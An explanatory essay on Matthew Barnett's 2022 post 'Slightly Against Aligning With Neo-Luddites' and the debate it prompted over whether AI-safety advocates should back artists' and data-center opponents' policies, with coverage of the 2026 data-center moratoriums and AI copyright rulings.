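# "Slightly Against Aligning With Neo-Luddites": should AI safety advocates ally with other opponents of AI?

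## What the post argues and what prompted it

Matthew Barnett's short essay *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* argues that people who worry that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction should not back the policies of artists and other critics of AI merely because those policies might slow the technology. Barnett posted it on 26 December 2022 to LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk, and to the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), which serves a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. People who worry about extinction from AI debate one another on both sites.

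"Slightly Against Aligning With Neo-Luddites" was published four months after Scott Alexander wrote about a related subject on his own blog, Astral Codex Ten, where the later post did not appear. Alexander's "Why Not Slow AI Progress?" is dated 8 August 2022, and the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) released an audio version the next day. Alexander began by noting how odd it is that people who work on AI safety socialise with people who work on capabilities (what AI systems can do), and often share an employer with them. It is as if Greenpeace and Exxon went to the same parties. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply on the AI Impacts blog, suggested that this happens because both camps want a technological utopia and see advanced AI as the best tool for building it. That helps explain why an alliance with artists against AI companies was a matter for debate, since many people in AI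 safety saw the companies as more natural allies.

### December 2022

Early that month, AI-generated pictures began to appear on the home page of ArtStation, a portfolio site for professional artists, many of them in film and video games. PetaPixel's *Artists Stage Mass Online Protest Against AI Image Generators* (2022) reports that on Tuesday 13 December members started uploading an image of the letters "AI" under a red prohibition sign, and by Wednesday thousands of copies had filled the site's trending page. The artists objected to seeing the output of a typed prompt next to work that had taken hundreds of hours, and to developers training the image generators on their work without asking.

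ArtStation answered that its guidelines did not forbid AI and that it did not want to become a "gatekeeper" who stifled AI research. Its moderators removed the protest images, according to Artnet News' *Independent Artists Are Fighting Back Against A.I. Image Generators*, and the artists posted new ones. By 16 December the company had added a "NoAI" tag that artists could use to withhold a work from AI systems. The artists were still dissatisfied because untagged work stayed available by default and they had to tag their pictures one at a time. Near the top of his post, Barnett cites the protest, hostile threads on Twitter, and the Concept Art Association's fundraising to hire a lobbyist for stricter copyright law.

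The other prompt was *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay Katja Grace (2022) published on 22 December. Grace complained that people who feared extinction from AI had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly safe superintelligence, yet dismissed the idea of stopping a dangerous one as too ambitious. She had no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow some AI research, but she thought the first guess should be "probably" and that the idea deserved a lot of thought before anyone rejected it.

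Slowing, as she used the word, could mean any of these:

- reducing the general pace of AI progress, as a fall in funding would;
- moving people and money from the riskier lines of work to others;
- halting a category of work until there is strong confidence that it is safe.

Her list of methods is long and mostly mundane, and nothing on it concerns copyright. People could decline to advance AI themselves, persuade researchers and funders to stop, or shame them in public. Laboratories could agree in advance when to pause, much as geneticists did at the Asilomar conference. Governments could restrict compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, by regulating its production and trade.

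Grace was answering Alexander, among others. In her summary, his reasons against slowing AI were roughly that a slowdown would restrain the United States and the most careful companies while reckless developers went ahead, that coordinating the whole world is very hard, and that campaigning against capabilities researchers would end a valuable friendship with them. She countered the feeling that restraint is radical with cases in which societies had held back useful technologies, such as nuclear energy and human cloning.

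Barnett wrote that he was sympathetic to many of Grace's arguments. He was arguing against a view he had heard from friends, that people worried about extinction should join forces with the artists to slow AI capabilities, whatever they thought of the artists' own reasons. A LessWrong commenter, scasper, who knew of nobody who wanted to adopt the artists' whole agenda, called this a straw man. Barnett does not name the friends, so it is hard for outsiders to tell who is right.

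### The words in the title

Barnett uses "alignment" in two easily confused senses within a few paragraphs. In AI research, it means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Aligning with neo-luddites means working to advance that group's policies.

"Neo-luddite" recalls the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machinery in the 1810s. Barnett doesn't define the term, but his examples are all people who dislike AI's effects on artists and their incomes. He says they do not fundamentally share the concern about existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. The label therefore covers people who oppose AI because of its effects on jobs, art or society, including many who would never use it for themselves.

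In the LessWrong discussion of Barnett's post, c.trout, a commenter who expected Barnett to count them as a neo-luddite, accused him of arguing with caricatures. The term "neo-luddite" suggests an irrational or blanket fear of technology. The visual artists c.trout had heard wanted developers to ask before training on copyrighted work, or pay for it, or both, but were not asking for a ban. They also pointed out that the music industry already got more careful treatment. c.trout was willing to reclaim "luddite" in some of its senses, and thought people should decide democratically what kind of society they want to live in, including whether one can make a living as an artist.

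This complaint also matters for Barnett's argument, which depends partly on a guess about which rules the artists would win. A movement that wants consent and payment may produce different rules from one that wants to get rid of image generators.

### The argument

Stripped of its illustrations, the post has five premises.

1. The choice is which rules to adopt, and not only how fast AI should go. AI development draws on several inputs, chiefly compute, data and better algorithms. A rule that blocks one of them leaves the others free, and the mix shapes the kind of AI that results. Some kinds are easier to align than others.
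2. Groups without the concern about extinction will propose the right rules only by coincidence.
3. Limits on data could make AI harder to align, because researchers might lose material that they need for the purpose.
4. Poor rules may lock out better ones. Lock-in is the tendency of a law, and of the agency that enforces it, to persist and to make a better arrangement harder to adopt.
5. If very powerful AI is more than five years away, better chances to regulate it will come. Extinction is a natural thing to care about, Barnett says, and more people will care about it as AI advances.

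He concludes that people worried about extinction should not endorse such rules on the ground that they are "better than nothing".

Barnett judges a rule by whether it promotes differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones instead of slowing everything equally. He also mentions a more familiar objection to partial restrictions, the overhang. If a law holds back one input while the rest improve, unused potential builds up, and AI may jump ahead suddenly when the law is lifted. But he says outright that this is not his main objection, which is that the restrictions are poorly targeted.

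Barnett uses copyright as his example. If Congress changed the law so that companies could train commercial models only on very permissively licensed data, such as works in the public domain, talking to the resulting AI might feel like talking to someone from more than 95 years ago. A more serious problem is that a company might no longer be able to get the particular text it wanted for alignment work. Barnett compares a neural network's design to marble and data to the sculptor, because the data determine which of the many possible programs results. He admits that nobody can yet tell which data will matter, and takes this as a reason not to restrict them arbitrarily.

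Taken alone, the first two premises show only that the artists' rules would be hit or miss, and even a rule that misses might gain a little time, which Barnett agrees is good on its face. To get from "probably not the best rule" to "do not support it", he needs to show some harm. He argues for harm in the third and fourth premises, but hedges both with "could" and "might". The fifth makes refusal easier to justify, because someone who turns down a poor rule today loses little if a better one is on the way.

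Barnett also thinks the artists are wrong on the merits. He writes that nearly free, personalised entertainment would be enormously valuable, and that protecting workers' incomes does not justify a technologically poorer world. This view is not one of his argument's premises, and he expected most LessWrong readers to share it. Readers who disagree, and who think companies owe artists payment in any case, have a reason to support some of these rules, but Barnett never weighs that reason.

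Barnett's objection is narrower than the post's title suggests. He objects to working for the artists' specific policies, but has no great objection to someone telling them, in effect, that they are right to want delay but wrong about why. He also makes an exception if very powerful AI is less than five years away. In that case, there may be little else to do but join vaguely friendly groups and help them pass badly designed rules, a course he calls "desperate, but sensible". His opening summary is stricter, allowing the exception only if the proposal is literally the only chance to regulate AI. The first condition could be met without the second, since less than five years may still leave time for more than one bill.

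Barnett addresses honesty in a single clause, saying that such an alliance might be "mildly dishonest", and then turns to consequences. He does not argue that it would damage AI safety advocates' credibility. That argument came mainly from later writers.

Barnett clarified what the post rules out in practice in a LessWrong exchange with David Manheim, a policy researcher. Manheim objected that policy depends on details, and that an abstraction such as "don't ally with X on topic Y" has little to do with how anyone makes a policy decision. He thought the post encouraged social condemnation of people who collaborated "with the enemy", without giving any criteria for when collaboration was good or bad. Barnett conceded that he had been vague, but named one thing he would not endorse: funding the artists' lobbyist. Manheim agreed that such a donation would be ineffective. Otherwise, Barnett said,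 he was asking people to be careful and not to rush. He was not asking anyone to shun the people he called neo-luddites. He then restored "Slightly" to the title to reflect his mixed feelings.

After that concession, Barnett's position is close to that of some of his critics. Lauro Langosco, another commenter, agreed that it would be bad to adopt whatever other groups proposed, but expected a successful alliance to look for shared interests and push only for those. Barnett's reply to Manheim is compatible with this approach. The remaining disagreement is over how often shared interests will lead to good rules.

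### Barnett's later position

In 2022 Barnett was advising people who wanted AI to slow down, and he accepted that delay could be useful. He has since argued for speeding it up. In February 2024, in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, an EA Forum thread he opened in 2020, he asked why effective altruists had done so little to explore the case for acceleration. That April he listed his reasons for optimism there. He thought alignment would probably be somewhat easy, based on dozens of hours spent testing GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. He also thought no single AI was likely to become strong enough to overthrow governments by surprise. Finally, he argued that societies tend to regulate new technologies too much, so campaigning for more rules would probably overshoot. This last reason partly resembles the fifth premise of the 2022 post, since both imply that regulation will come without a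 hurried alliance, but in 2022 he was still hoping for well-aimed rules.

In 2025 Barnett founded Mechanize with Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil. All three had worked at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. The launch announcement, which the blogger thezvi quoted in *You Better Mechanize*, described a startup developing virtual work environments. The founders aim to automate jobs entirely. Fortune reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. In later comments on the EA Forum, Barnett describes himself as one of very few people who know the arguments for AI risk well and still work "toward accelerating AI". He answered the suggestion that money had shaped his views by saying that he had been publicly sceptical of proposals to pause AI since at least 2023, before he thought of starting a company.

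His essays since then go further. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the argument that superintelligent AI will kill everyone. They expect developers to make AI safe the way engineers made cars and planes safe, by releasing versions and fixing what goes wrong. In *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, Barnett compares pausing AI now to pausing electricity in 1880. He still regards human extinction as a small but credible risk. He also still expects a long wait, with a median date of around 2045 for AI that speeds up world economic growth tenfold.

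One of these essays is hard to reconcile with the 2022 post. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses, and that bans only delay the result. Discussing two of Grace's own examples, they argue that nuclear power was easy to restrain because coal and gas could replace it, and that human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. The first premise of the 2022 post was that people can choose the constraints on AI, and that this choice determines what kind of AI they get. If the later essay is right, even a well-targeted rule can do little to change the kind of AI people get, and Barnett's earlier distinction between good and bad ways of slowing AI matters much less.

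## Would rules sought for other reasons slow the dangerous parts of AI?

### Three inputs

Barnett sees three main inputs to AI progress: compute, data and algorithms. His first premise is a response to people who treat progress as a single quantity and would slow it by any available means. If Congress barred AI companies from using most of the text on the internet, they could still buy more chips or look for algorithms that learn more from less text. They might reach AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what a human mind can) later. Barnett also expects that restricting data would lead to a different AGI than restricting compute would.

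Barnett therefore judges a rule by differential technological development, not by how long it delays AI. A rule that set capabilities research back by six months and alignment research by a year would delay AI but leave people less ready for it. But the post gives little help in sorting real proposals. Barnett does not say whether limits on compute are better than limits on data, and he names no rule he would support.

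The overhang is a separate worry about what happens when a rule ends. If a law caps the size of training runs (the computations that produce a model) for four years, and the price of computing halves every two years, a company can buy four times as much compute for the same money when the cap ends, and use all of it at once. Without the cap, it would have scaled up in steps, with time to notice problems along the way. Barnett thinks such a jump would very likely add to the danger. Poor targeting is a special reason to distrust the artists, but the overhang is not, because it can follow any partial or temporary restriction, including one designed by people worried about extinction.

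Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, made the idea of targeting more exact in the LessWrong discussion of Barnett's post. She imagined three amounts of compute and data:

- the least that would produce transformative AI if its developers had all the key algorithms and made no attempt at alignment;
- the larger amount that would produce an aligned one;
- the amount that algorithms like today's would need. Kosoy thinks these lack some key ingredients and could find them only by brute force, as evolution did in producing humans. She expects the result to be unaligned.

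If the brute-force amount is the largest, as she guesses, the best cap is just below it, which blocks brute force but still allows an aligned design. The worst cap is too low for an aligned design but high enough for an unaligned one. A cap below all three amounts delays all three approaches, but if a government then raises it gradually, the cap will pass through the worst range.

Kosoy thought most restrictions on data and compute might well be good on balance, though she called her overall conclusion uncertain. Her model partly supports Barnett, since someone who sets a cap to protect artists' incomes would hit the right zone only by luck. But it also counts against him, because nobody knows where the thresholds lie, so people who care about extinction can't aim at them with confidence either.

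The inputs are also less separate than Barnett suggests. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which take compute, so a limit on compute slows algorithmic progress too.

### Is a badly aimed rule better than none?

John Maxwell replied to Barnett on the EA Forum that nobody chose the existing rules because they were good for alignment. He guessed that a randomly written AI regulation would therefore have about a 50% chance of improving on them.

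Barnett disagreed. He wrote that existing law is the result of thousands of years of experiments in dealing with new technologies and threats, so much of it is already relevant to alignment. A random change to it would have even odds of helping only if AI were unlike any risk people had faced before, and he wasn't willing to claim that. Maxwell replied that the artists' bills would not be random, because they would have to pass the same legislatures that produced the rest of the law. He added that if AI is transformative, it more or less is unlike earlier risks, and if it isn't, the rules matter much less.

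Maxwell has the stronger argument here, because a legislature can't learn from long experience with factories and medicines whether companies should train on pictures from ArtStation. But his 50% is only the chance that a rule helps, and leaves out how much good or harm the rule does. Even odds of a small gain or a large and lasting loss make a bad bet, and whether the loss would last depends on Barnett's separate premise about lock-in.

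In his first comment, Maxwell had also offered Barnett an argument he thought was better for the same conclusion. Strict limits on data would favour small and open-source projects, and he didn't want advanced AI to end up on the margins, as pirated films do on BitTorrent. Barnett agreed and said he hadn't thought to put it in the post. Maxwell preferred to make AI companies pay a licence fee to every artist in their training data who signed up, which would take profit from the companies without driving the work underground. Many artists wanted something close to this, so Maxwell, who was worried about extinction, had looked at the details and found a rule that suited both sides.

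In the LessWrong thread under Barnett's post, scasper argued that even a poorly aimed rule can be useful, because any regulation that makes risky AI harder to develop or less rewarding will slow it. For example, copyright law that made image generators difficult to build would hold back research that could later feed into riskier multimodal systems. It would also reduce the income of companies that are speeding up AI, deny that income to new companies, and set a legal precedent that courts and legislators could use against other kinds of model.

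How much lost income would slow the dangerous parts of AI depends on which companies lose it. A company that sells mainly pictures would lose much more than one that sells mainly text and code, but general-purpose systems that produce text and code are closer to what people fear. The precedent set by such rules could matter more than the lost income, though it could also encourage the wrong kind of rules.

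Another commenter, Jsevillamol, thought the missing step was to look at what the artists were likely to ask for, and listed four demands.

1. Remove copyright protection from AI-generated images. This would make image generation less profitable, but Jsevillamol found it odd to hold AI content to a different standard from human work.
2. Require developers to get artists' consent before training on their work. Training would become more of a nuisance, but a market in carefully assembled datasets might follow.
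3. Require labels on AI content. Jsevillamol judged this slightly good for safety, and noted that people in AI safety had already argued for it.
4. Press social media companies to show AI content to fewer people. This too would lower profits.

Jsevillamol was agnostic about all of the artists' demands except labels. The demands are a fair illustration of the second premise, since one helps a little, three might help or hurt, and none concerns compute. That doesn't justify rejecting the artists' whole programme, and Jsevillamol advised judging each policy separately.

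Other readers worried about which developers the rules would affect. Chris_Leong feared that copyright limits would slow responsible Western projects but not less responsible ones elsewhere. Noosphere89 quoted a similar concern from the safety researcher Rohin Shah. If the public demanded compute limits for "AGI companies", the limits might bind the companies with safety teams and miss those that say they are only building powerful tools. Both objections apply even to carefully written rules, although someone drafting a rule with Shah's concern in mind can at least define its terms to cover both kinds of company.

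### The data center fights of 2026

The artists wanted limits on data. By 2026 a much larger movement was opposing data centers, the buildings full of chips that supply the compute to train and run AI. By then someone was also openly advocating the alliance Barnett had warned about. The LessWrong post *Why not take the AI fight to the ground* recommends joining the opponents of data centers. Its author doesn't consider a moratorium good policy, but would tolerate "bits and pieces" of one if it strengthened the bloc against AI.

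New York was the first state to act. On 14 July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order pausing state environmental permits for data centers that use at least 50 megawatts, for up to one year (Brookings, *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*). Fifty megawatts is roughly the demand of 37,500 American homes. Hochul cited utility bills, natural resources and uncertainty for New Yorkers (quoted in Foundation for American Innovation, *New York Just Banned Data Centers. Now What?*, 2026). State legislators had already passed a broader moratorium, which was still awaiting her signature in October, when New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would urge her to sign it (Yildirim, *Zohran Mamdani Backs Major Expansion of New York’s Data Center Moratorium*, 2026).

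Maine's legislature had earlier passed a data center moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. In her letter, quoted in Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*, she called a pause "appropriate" and said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project already under way in the town of Jay. In August, Texas, where land and power have drawn many developers, froze approvals for data centers seeking a grid connection until the state finished an audit, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026).

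On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and the result went against data centers in 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. The measures that passed included five complete bans and twelve partial ones. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four of its towns banned only data centers that use more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

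The national proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would halt new data center construction and upgrades everywhere in the United States until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation, according to the AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*. The bill's findings, published on the Office of Senator Sanders' *AI Data Center Moratorium* page, include a warning from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AI has a 10 to 20 percent chance of wiping people out, and Larry Ellison's prediction of constant surveillance. Barnett's label does not fit the sponsors neatly, since extinction is one of their stated reasons. Congress had made no strong move towards a federal pause by August.

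### What the opponents want

Heatmap, a news site about energy and climate, commissioned a poll of 4,118 registered voters in May 2026. More than seven in ten opposed new data centers near their homes, up from just over four in ten the previous autumn. More than half said data centers were largely responsible for rising electricity prices, and nearly half were pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives. A majority, including 55% of Republicans, backed a national halt to data center construction. By August, local opposition had reached 75%, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026).

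The blogger Andy Masley noticed that commentators of every kind read these polls as proof of what they already believed. Masley worries about advanced AI and has spent about a year and a half correcting claims about data centers' use of water and power. He thinks people oppose data centers mainly because of what they have heard about them, and admits this conclusion is convenient for him.

His best evidence is a Gallup survey that asked opponents to explain their view in their own words. Gallup sorted 14% of the answers under negative views of AI and 13% under specific concerns about it. Even if no opponent was counted in both groups, at least 73% did not mention AI. A Fox News poll in July that asked voters for their main reason had similar results. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) also supports him. It found that opposition grew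 by 12 points in four months, to 61%, while views of AI's long-term effects hardly changed.

Others doubt that electricity and water explain so much anger. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, a LessWrong post, points out that people would now rather live near a coal plant, which does far more harm to its neighbours, and that arguments about costs and benefits persuade very few of them. But people who have heard for three years that data centers drain rivers might well feel that way without having any view about AI. In Masley's own figures, though, an "AI data center" polls noticeably worse than a traditional one, which he suggests may be because people expect it to be bigger.

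David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, reads the elections differently. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026), he argues that voters want a pause on AI itself, and cites polls in which Americans of all parties favour one. Both men can be right, since a voter can tell a pollster that AI should pause and still oppose a local data center because of electricity bills. Most opponents of data centers do give reasons unrelated to extinction, so Barnett's guess holds up on the factual half of the second premise. That doesn't settle whether the rules they seek would miss the dangerous parts of AI.

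### Where the bans land

Masley thinks data center bans do miss the dangerous parts of AI, though he calls his opinions "not-super-confident". Data centers for training mostly need power and empty land, and America has plenty of land. When one county refuses a project, others usually compete for it. Frontier training, in which companies produce their most capable models, takes place on perhaps a dozen campuses, and he knew of no ban that had blocked one of them. The bans mostly restrict capacity for running models that already exist. AI then becomes slower and more expensive for the public while training continues, and people lose touch with what the newest systems can do. By Barnett's standard, this is nearly the opposite of good targeting. Pressure to scatter computing among smaller buildings would also make it harder to see where frontier training is happening.

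Masley also fears that a politician who bans data centers will get credit for being tough on AI, leaving the next person to argue for a second AI bill that voters may see as unnecessary. So far the evidence on this is mixed at worst. In September Sanders, a sponsor of the national moratorium, introduced a bill with Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development.

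To show how little one state can do, Masley cites an estimate by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, that a one-year ban on data centers in one state would probably delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. Masley doesn't give the calculation, but he says it assumes that nobody builds the blocked data centers elsewhere. He finds this unrealistic, and without that assumption the delay would be even shorter. Multiplying by fifty states gives only 10 to 21 days, though this figure is crude because states differ greatly in how much they build and a national ban would leave developers no other state to move to.

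Supporters and opponents of data center bans agree that projects move when they meet resistance. The AI Now Institute, which wants a federal ban, describes a project that moved across a state line after Memphis residents objected. The economist Noah Smith wrote in August, in *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* on his blog Noahpinion, that a few state bans would not affect AI progress because states like Texas take the new industries that states like New York refuse. But his argument depends on the projects having somewhere to go, and Texas had just imposed its own freeze.

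The national totals are harder to dismiss. Live in the Future, a blog, reported in July that the investment research firm Bernstein counted 38 gigawatts of planned capacity, worth about $380 billion, as "stranded" by local and state opposition. The blog says this is 2.5 times all the data centers now operating in the United States. It calls the total nationwide in one sentence and North American in the next, so the American share is uncertain. Stranded projects are also stalled, not necessarily cancelled, and developers announce more than they build. Firm cancellations are much rarer. Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash* counts at least 25 in 2025.

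Investors' retreat, as well as opposition, is holding back data center construction. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, attribute much of that retreat to weak returns, citing a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn $3.6 trillion from it. If construction slows in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay the protesters caused.

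Masley concedes that he could be badly wrong if the backlash grew into a national moratorium with strict export controls to keep China from catching up, which he thinks might be good AI governance. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, so a national ban would cover most of the world's frontier computing. Without export controls, much of the new building could move abroad, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that Gulf states are courting developers.

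Krueger wants a moratorium on AI, but thinks a moratorium on data centers "isn't enough". He and his co-authors propose to stop making chips that can train models and instead make chips that can only run approved models. Such a rule would stop the training that local bans allow, while still permitting the everyday uses they restrict. It depends on finding existing chips, and Krueger's team thinks governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of them.

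## Would limits on training data make AI harder to align?

Barnett needs his third premise to show that limits on training data would be harmful and not just badly targeted. His thought experiment about models trained on public domain text contains two claims. The first is that such a model would seem odd, like a person from another era, since older American works generally enter the public domain only 95 years after publication. This would annoy customers, but it would not in itself make the AI more likely to escape human control. The second is that a company would lose access to particular text it wanted for alignment. Only the second claim bears on extinction, and Barnett gives no example of such a text.

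### What alignment needs from data

In the LessWrong discussion of Barnett's post, alignment researcher Quintin Pope suggested how limits on training data could make alignment harder. He thought the best hopes for alignment all start with imitation learning, in which a model learns to reproduce what people do. Language models pick up human values mainly by predicting text that people wrote. If the law shrinks the pool of writers, the imitation becomes less reliable and may miss subtler values. Pope also thought this could be unfair to the people left out, who would lose the chance to influence the first transformative AI systems. That complaint is strong against a rule that allows training only on public domain text, which would leave out nearly everyone alive. It is weaker against a rule requiring consent, since people could choose to be included.

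Jsevillamol doubted that the data useful for alignment is public, and thought it more likely to be scores and direct feedback on a model's answers, which copyright law would hardly affect. Lauro Langosco agreed that a ban on collecting conversations from ChatGPT users might do harm, but said the artists weren't lobbying for one. He thought any strong restriction would clearly slow capabilities, while its effects on alignment were speculative and probably weaker.

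Pope and Jsevillamol were partly talking about different stages of training. A model learns most of what it knows about people's values in pretraining, when it is trained to predict enormous amounts of text. In post-training, developers use examples and feedback to make it act on that knowledge. A copyright rule would mostly restrict pretraining.

In a more radical reply on the EA Forum, John Maxwell argued that an alignment method that fails on public domain text was probably never sound. The whole internet is also an arbitrary slice of the data that could exist, so he saw little reason to trust a method that works only on that larger slice. He suggested that developers could get the method working on a little data, then add more to improve the model before using it for anything critical. Maxwell wanted an "alignment overhang", meaning alignment techniques that work with a small dataset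 and work even better with a large one. He suspected that plentiful data let OpenAI neglect hard problems such as adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model. He conceded that his argument would fail for any safety problem that appears only with a large dataset.

Barnett answered with a passage from Grace's essay about the habit of treating every force as either zero or unlimited. Real quantities are finite, and the amount of data might decide whether alignment succeeds. Barnett's argument is stronger, because Maxwell treats a method as either sound or unsound, but a method that learns from examples may fail less often when it has more of them.

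But Barnett conceded that he leaned, with low confidence, towards thinking that an arbitrary loss of 98% of the data would not make the difference between success and failure. He was sure, however, that arbitrary limits were very unlikely to help alignment. His third premise therefore rests on a modest chance of serious harm, and anyone judging the limits would have to weigh that chance against the time they might gain.

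The commenter scasper wrote that it matters little whether a law makes alignment research harder, unless it hinders that research more than it hinders risky research. Scasper asked for a concrete story in which that would happen, and nobody in the thread offered one.

Barnett's fear that limits on training data would make AI harder to align is coherent, but that doesn't make it likely. Companies improve their models at mathematics and programming partly by having them attempt problems and rewarding answers that a computer verifies as correct, which requires little human writing. If a law removed most modern writing from training data, models might regain those skills faster than an understanding of what people today want. But companies can also replace some human feedback with feedback from other models, so alignment work might recover too.

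### Kosoy's thresholds in numbers

A limit could also harm alignment by leaving too little data for a safe design, whichever texts it removed. Vanessa Kosoy describes this danger in a model with three thresholds. She gave no figures, so these are invented. Suppose that unaligned transformative AI takes 10 units of resources if its developers have all the key algorithms, aligned AI takes 30, and brute force with algorithms like today's takes 100.

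| Legal cap | Unaligned AI with key algorithms (10) | Aligned AI (30) | Brute-force unaligned AI (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| 20 | Possible | Blocked | Blocked |
| 50 | Possible | Possible | Blocked |
| 150 | Possible | Possible | Possible |

A cap of 20 is the dangerous one because, once someone finds the key algorithms, the only transformative AI anyone can legally build is unaligned. A cap of 50 is the best of the four, but a careless developer with the right algorithms could still build unaligned AI.

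The order of the last two thresholds is only Kosoy's guess. If aligned AI needed 100 units and brute force needed 30, a cap of 50 would block the aligned design but permit brute force. No cap could block brute force without also blocking the aligned design.

She was surer that aligned AI needs more than unaligned AI built with the same knowledge, but how much more is an open question. The gap could be small, because a solid theory should improve both capabilities and alignment, and an AI able to transform the world should be able to work out human values if motivated to. It could be large if safeguards take a lot of resources to run, or if developers must avoid efficient methods that they don't understand. If the thresholds were 10 and 11 instead of 10 and 30, hardly any cap would be dangerous in the way that a cap of 20 is.

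The single scale is a simplification too. Kosoy pointed out that data and compute are separate resources, so aligned AI might need more of one and less of the other than unaligned AI. Copyright law would limit only data, and would do so by ownership and age, so it is hard to place on her scale.

### What the artists asked for and got

The Concept Art Association, which represents artists who work in entertainment, was raising money for a lobbyist when ArtStation's members protested. Its fundraising page, *Protecting Artists from AI Technologies*, shows $285,560 from 5,191 donors. The largest item in the first budget was $187,500 to employ a full-time lobbyist in Washington for a year.

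The association's demands were stricter than some of Barnett's critics believed. It wanted the consent and payment that c.trout had described, including a payment every time a company used an artist's work to generate something. It also wanted models that specialise in pictures, sound or film to use public domain content or legally purchased stock, and it wanted companies to urgently remove artists' work from existing datasets and models. It accepted that some companies might have to destroy their current models. For image generators, this is fairly close to Barnett's scenario, except that artists could opt in.

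The association asked for nothing comparable for text, and c.trout's objection holds up better there. c.trout called it "a serious stretch" to get from the artists' demands to a chatbot trained on text from another century. The same comment compared Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with Dance Diffusion, a music generator whose makers had faced tighter copyright limits. c.trout couldn't see how anyone would evaluate whether Dance Diffusion was less aligned.

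Within about a year of launching the campaign, the Concept Art Association had gained a lot of access to Congress. Its lobbyist joined meetings with a dozen congressional offices, and its board member Karla Ortiz testified to a Senate subcommittee. Senator Chuck Schumer's framework for AI legislation mentioned copyright and support for creators, which the association counted as a huge success. Representative Ted Lieu's bill for an AI commission required a place on it for the creative community. None of this limited what data companies could train AI on. The association's appeal for a second year shows $41,930 raised towards a goal of about $272,000.

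### What the courts have decided

Authors and newspapers led the larger fight over text, which took place in court. Most of the cases depend on fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

Two federal judges in California ruled on AI training in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that companies may train on books they have bought legally, but not on pirated ones, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the company, but warned that such copying would often be illegal. Both judges limited their rulings to the facts before them, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use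 Rulings to Case Records* explains, so neither ruling gives every developer permission to train on books.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, then settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book (Broadband Breakfast, *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude*, 2026). A judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026 (Authors Guild, *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement*, 2026), and several people have appealed (Writer Beware, *Anthropic Settlement Update*, 2026). The settlement penalizes Anthropic for how it acquired the books but doesn't stop it from buying the same books and training on them.

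The first decision by a federal appeals court went against the developer, ROSS Intelligence, which had built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that contractors wrote about 25,000 memos as training data, each pairing a legal question with passages graded for relevance. They based the questions on headnotes, the short summaries that editors write for the rival service Westlaw. ROSS never showed its users the headnotes.

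On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit ruled that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 Westlaw headnotes. The court focused on the finished product rather than the training step, because the product had the same purpose as Westlaw and was meant to replace it. ROSS could have written its questions from about ten million free judicial opinions, but it used the headnotes because that was quicker. The court wrote, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

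The Third Circuit judges called the Westlaw dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" (TechSpot, *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026). The court stressed that the system did not generate text, but lawyers expect others to test its reasoning against chatbots soon (Law360, *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*). The main test is the combined litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. The parties have asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups (Hendrix, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026). *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) describes the question as unsettled.

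Nearly four years after Barnett's post, no court has limited commercial models to public-domain data, and Congress has not overhauled copyright law. scasper had predicted that Congress would not. The rulings have mainly made companies pay for data, which hinders the alignment researcher in Barnett's post much less than a ban would, since a company that wants a certain book can buy it.

One part of the ROSS decision should concern that researcher. If a company copied text to make its chatbot safer, a court might treat the safety work as one more step in building a commercial product. The company's better defence would be that the chatbot does not replace the text it copied.

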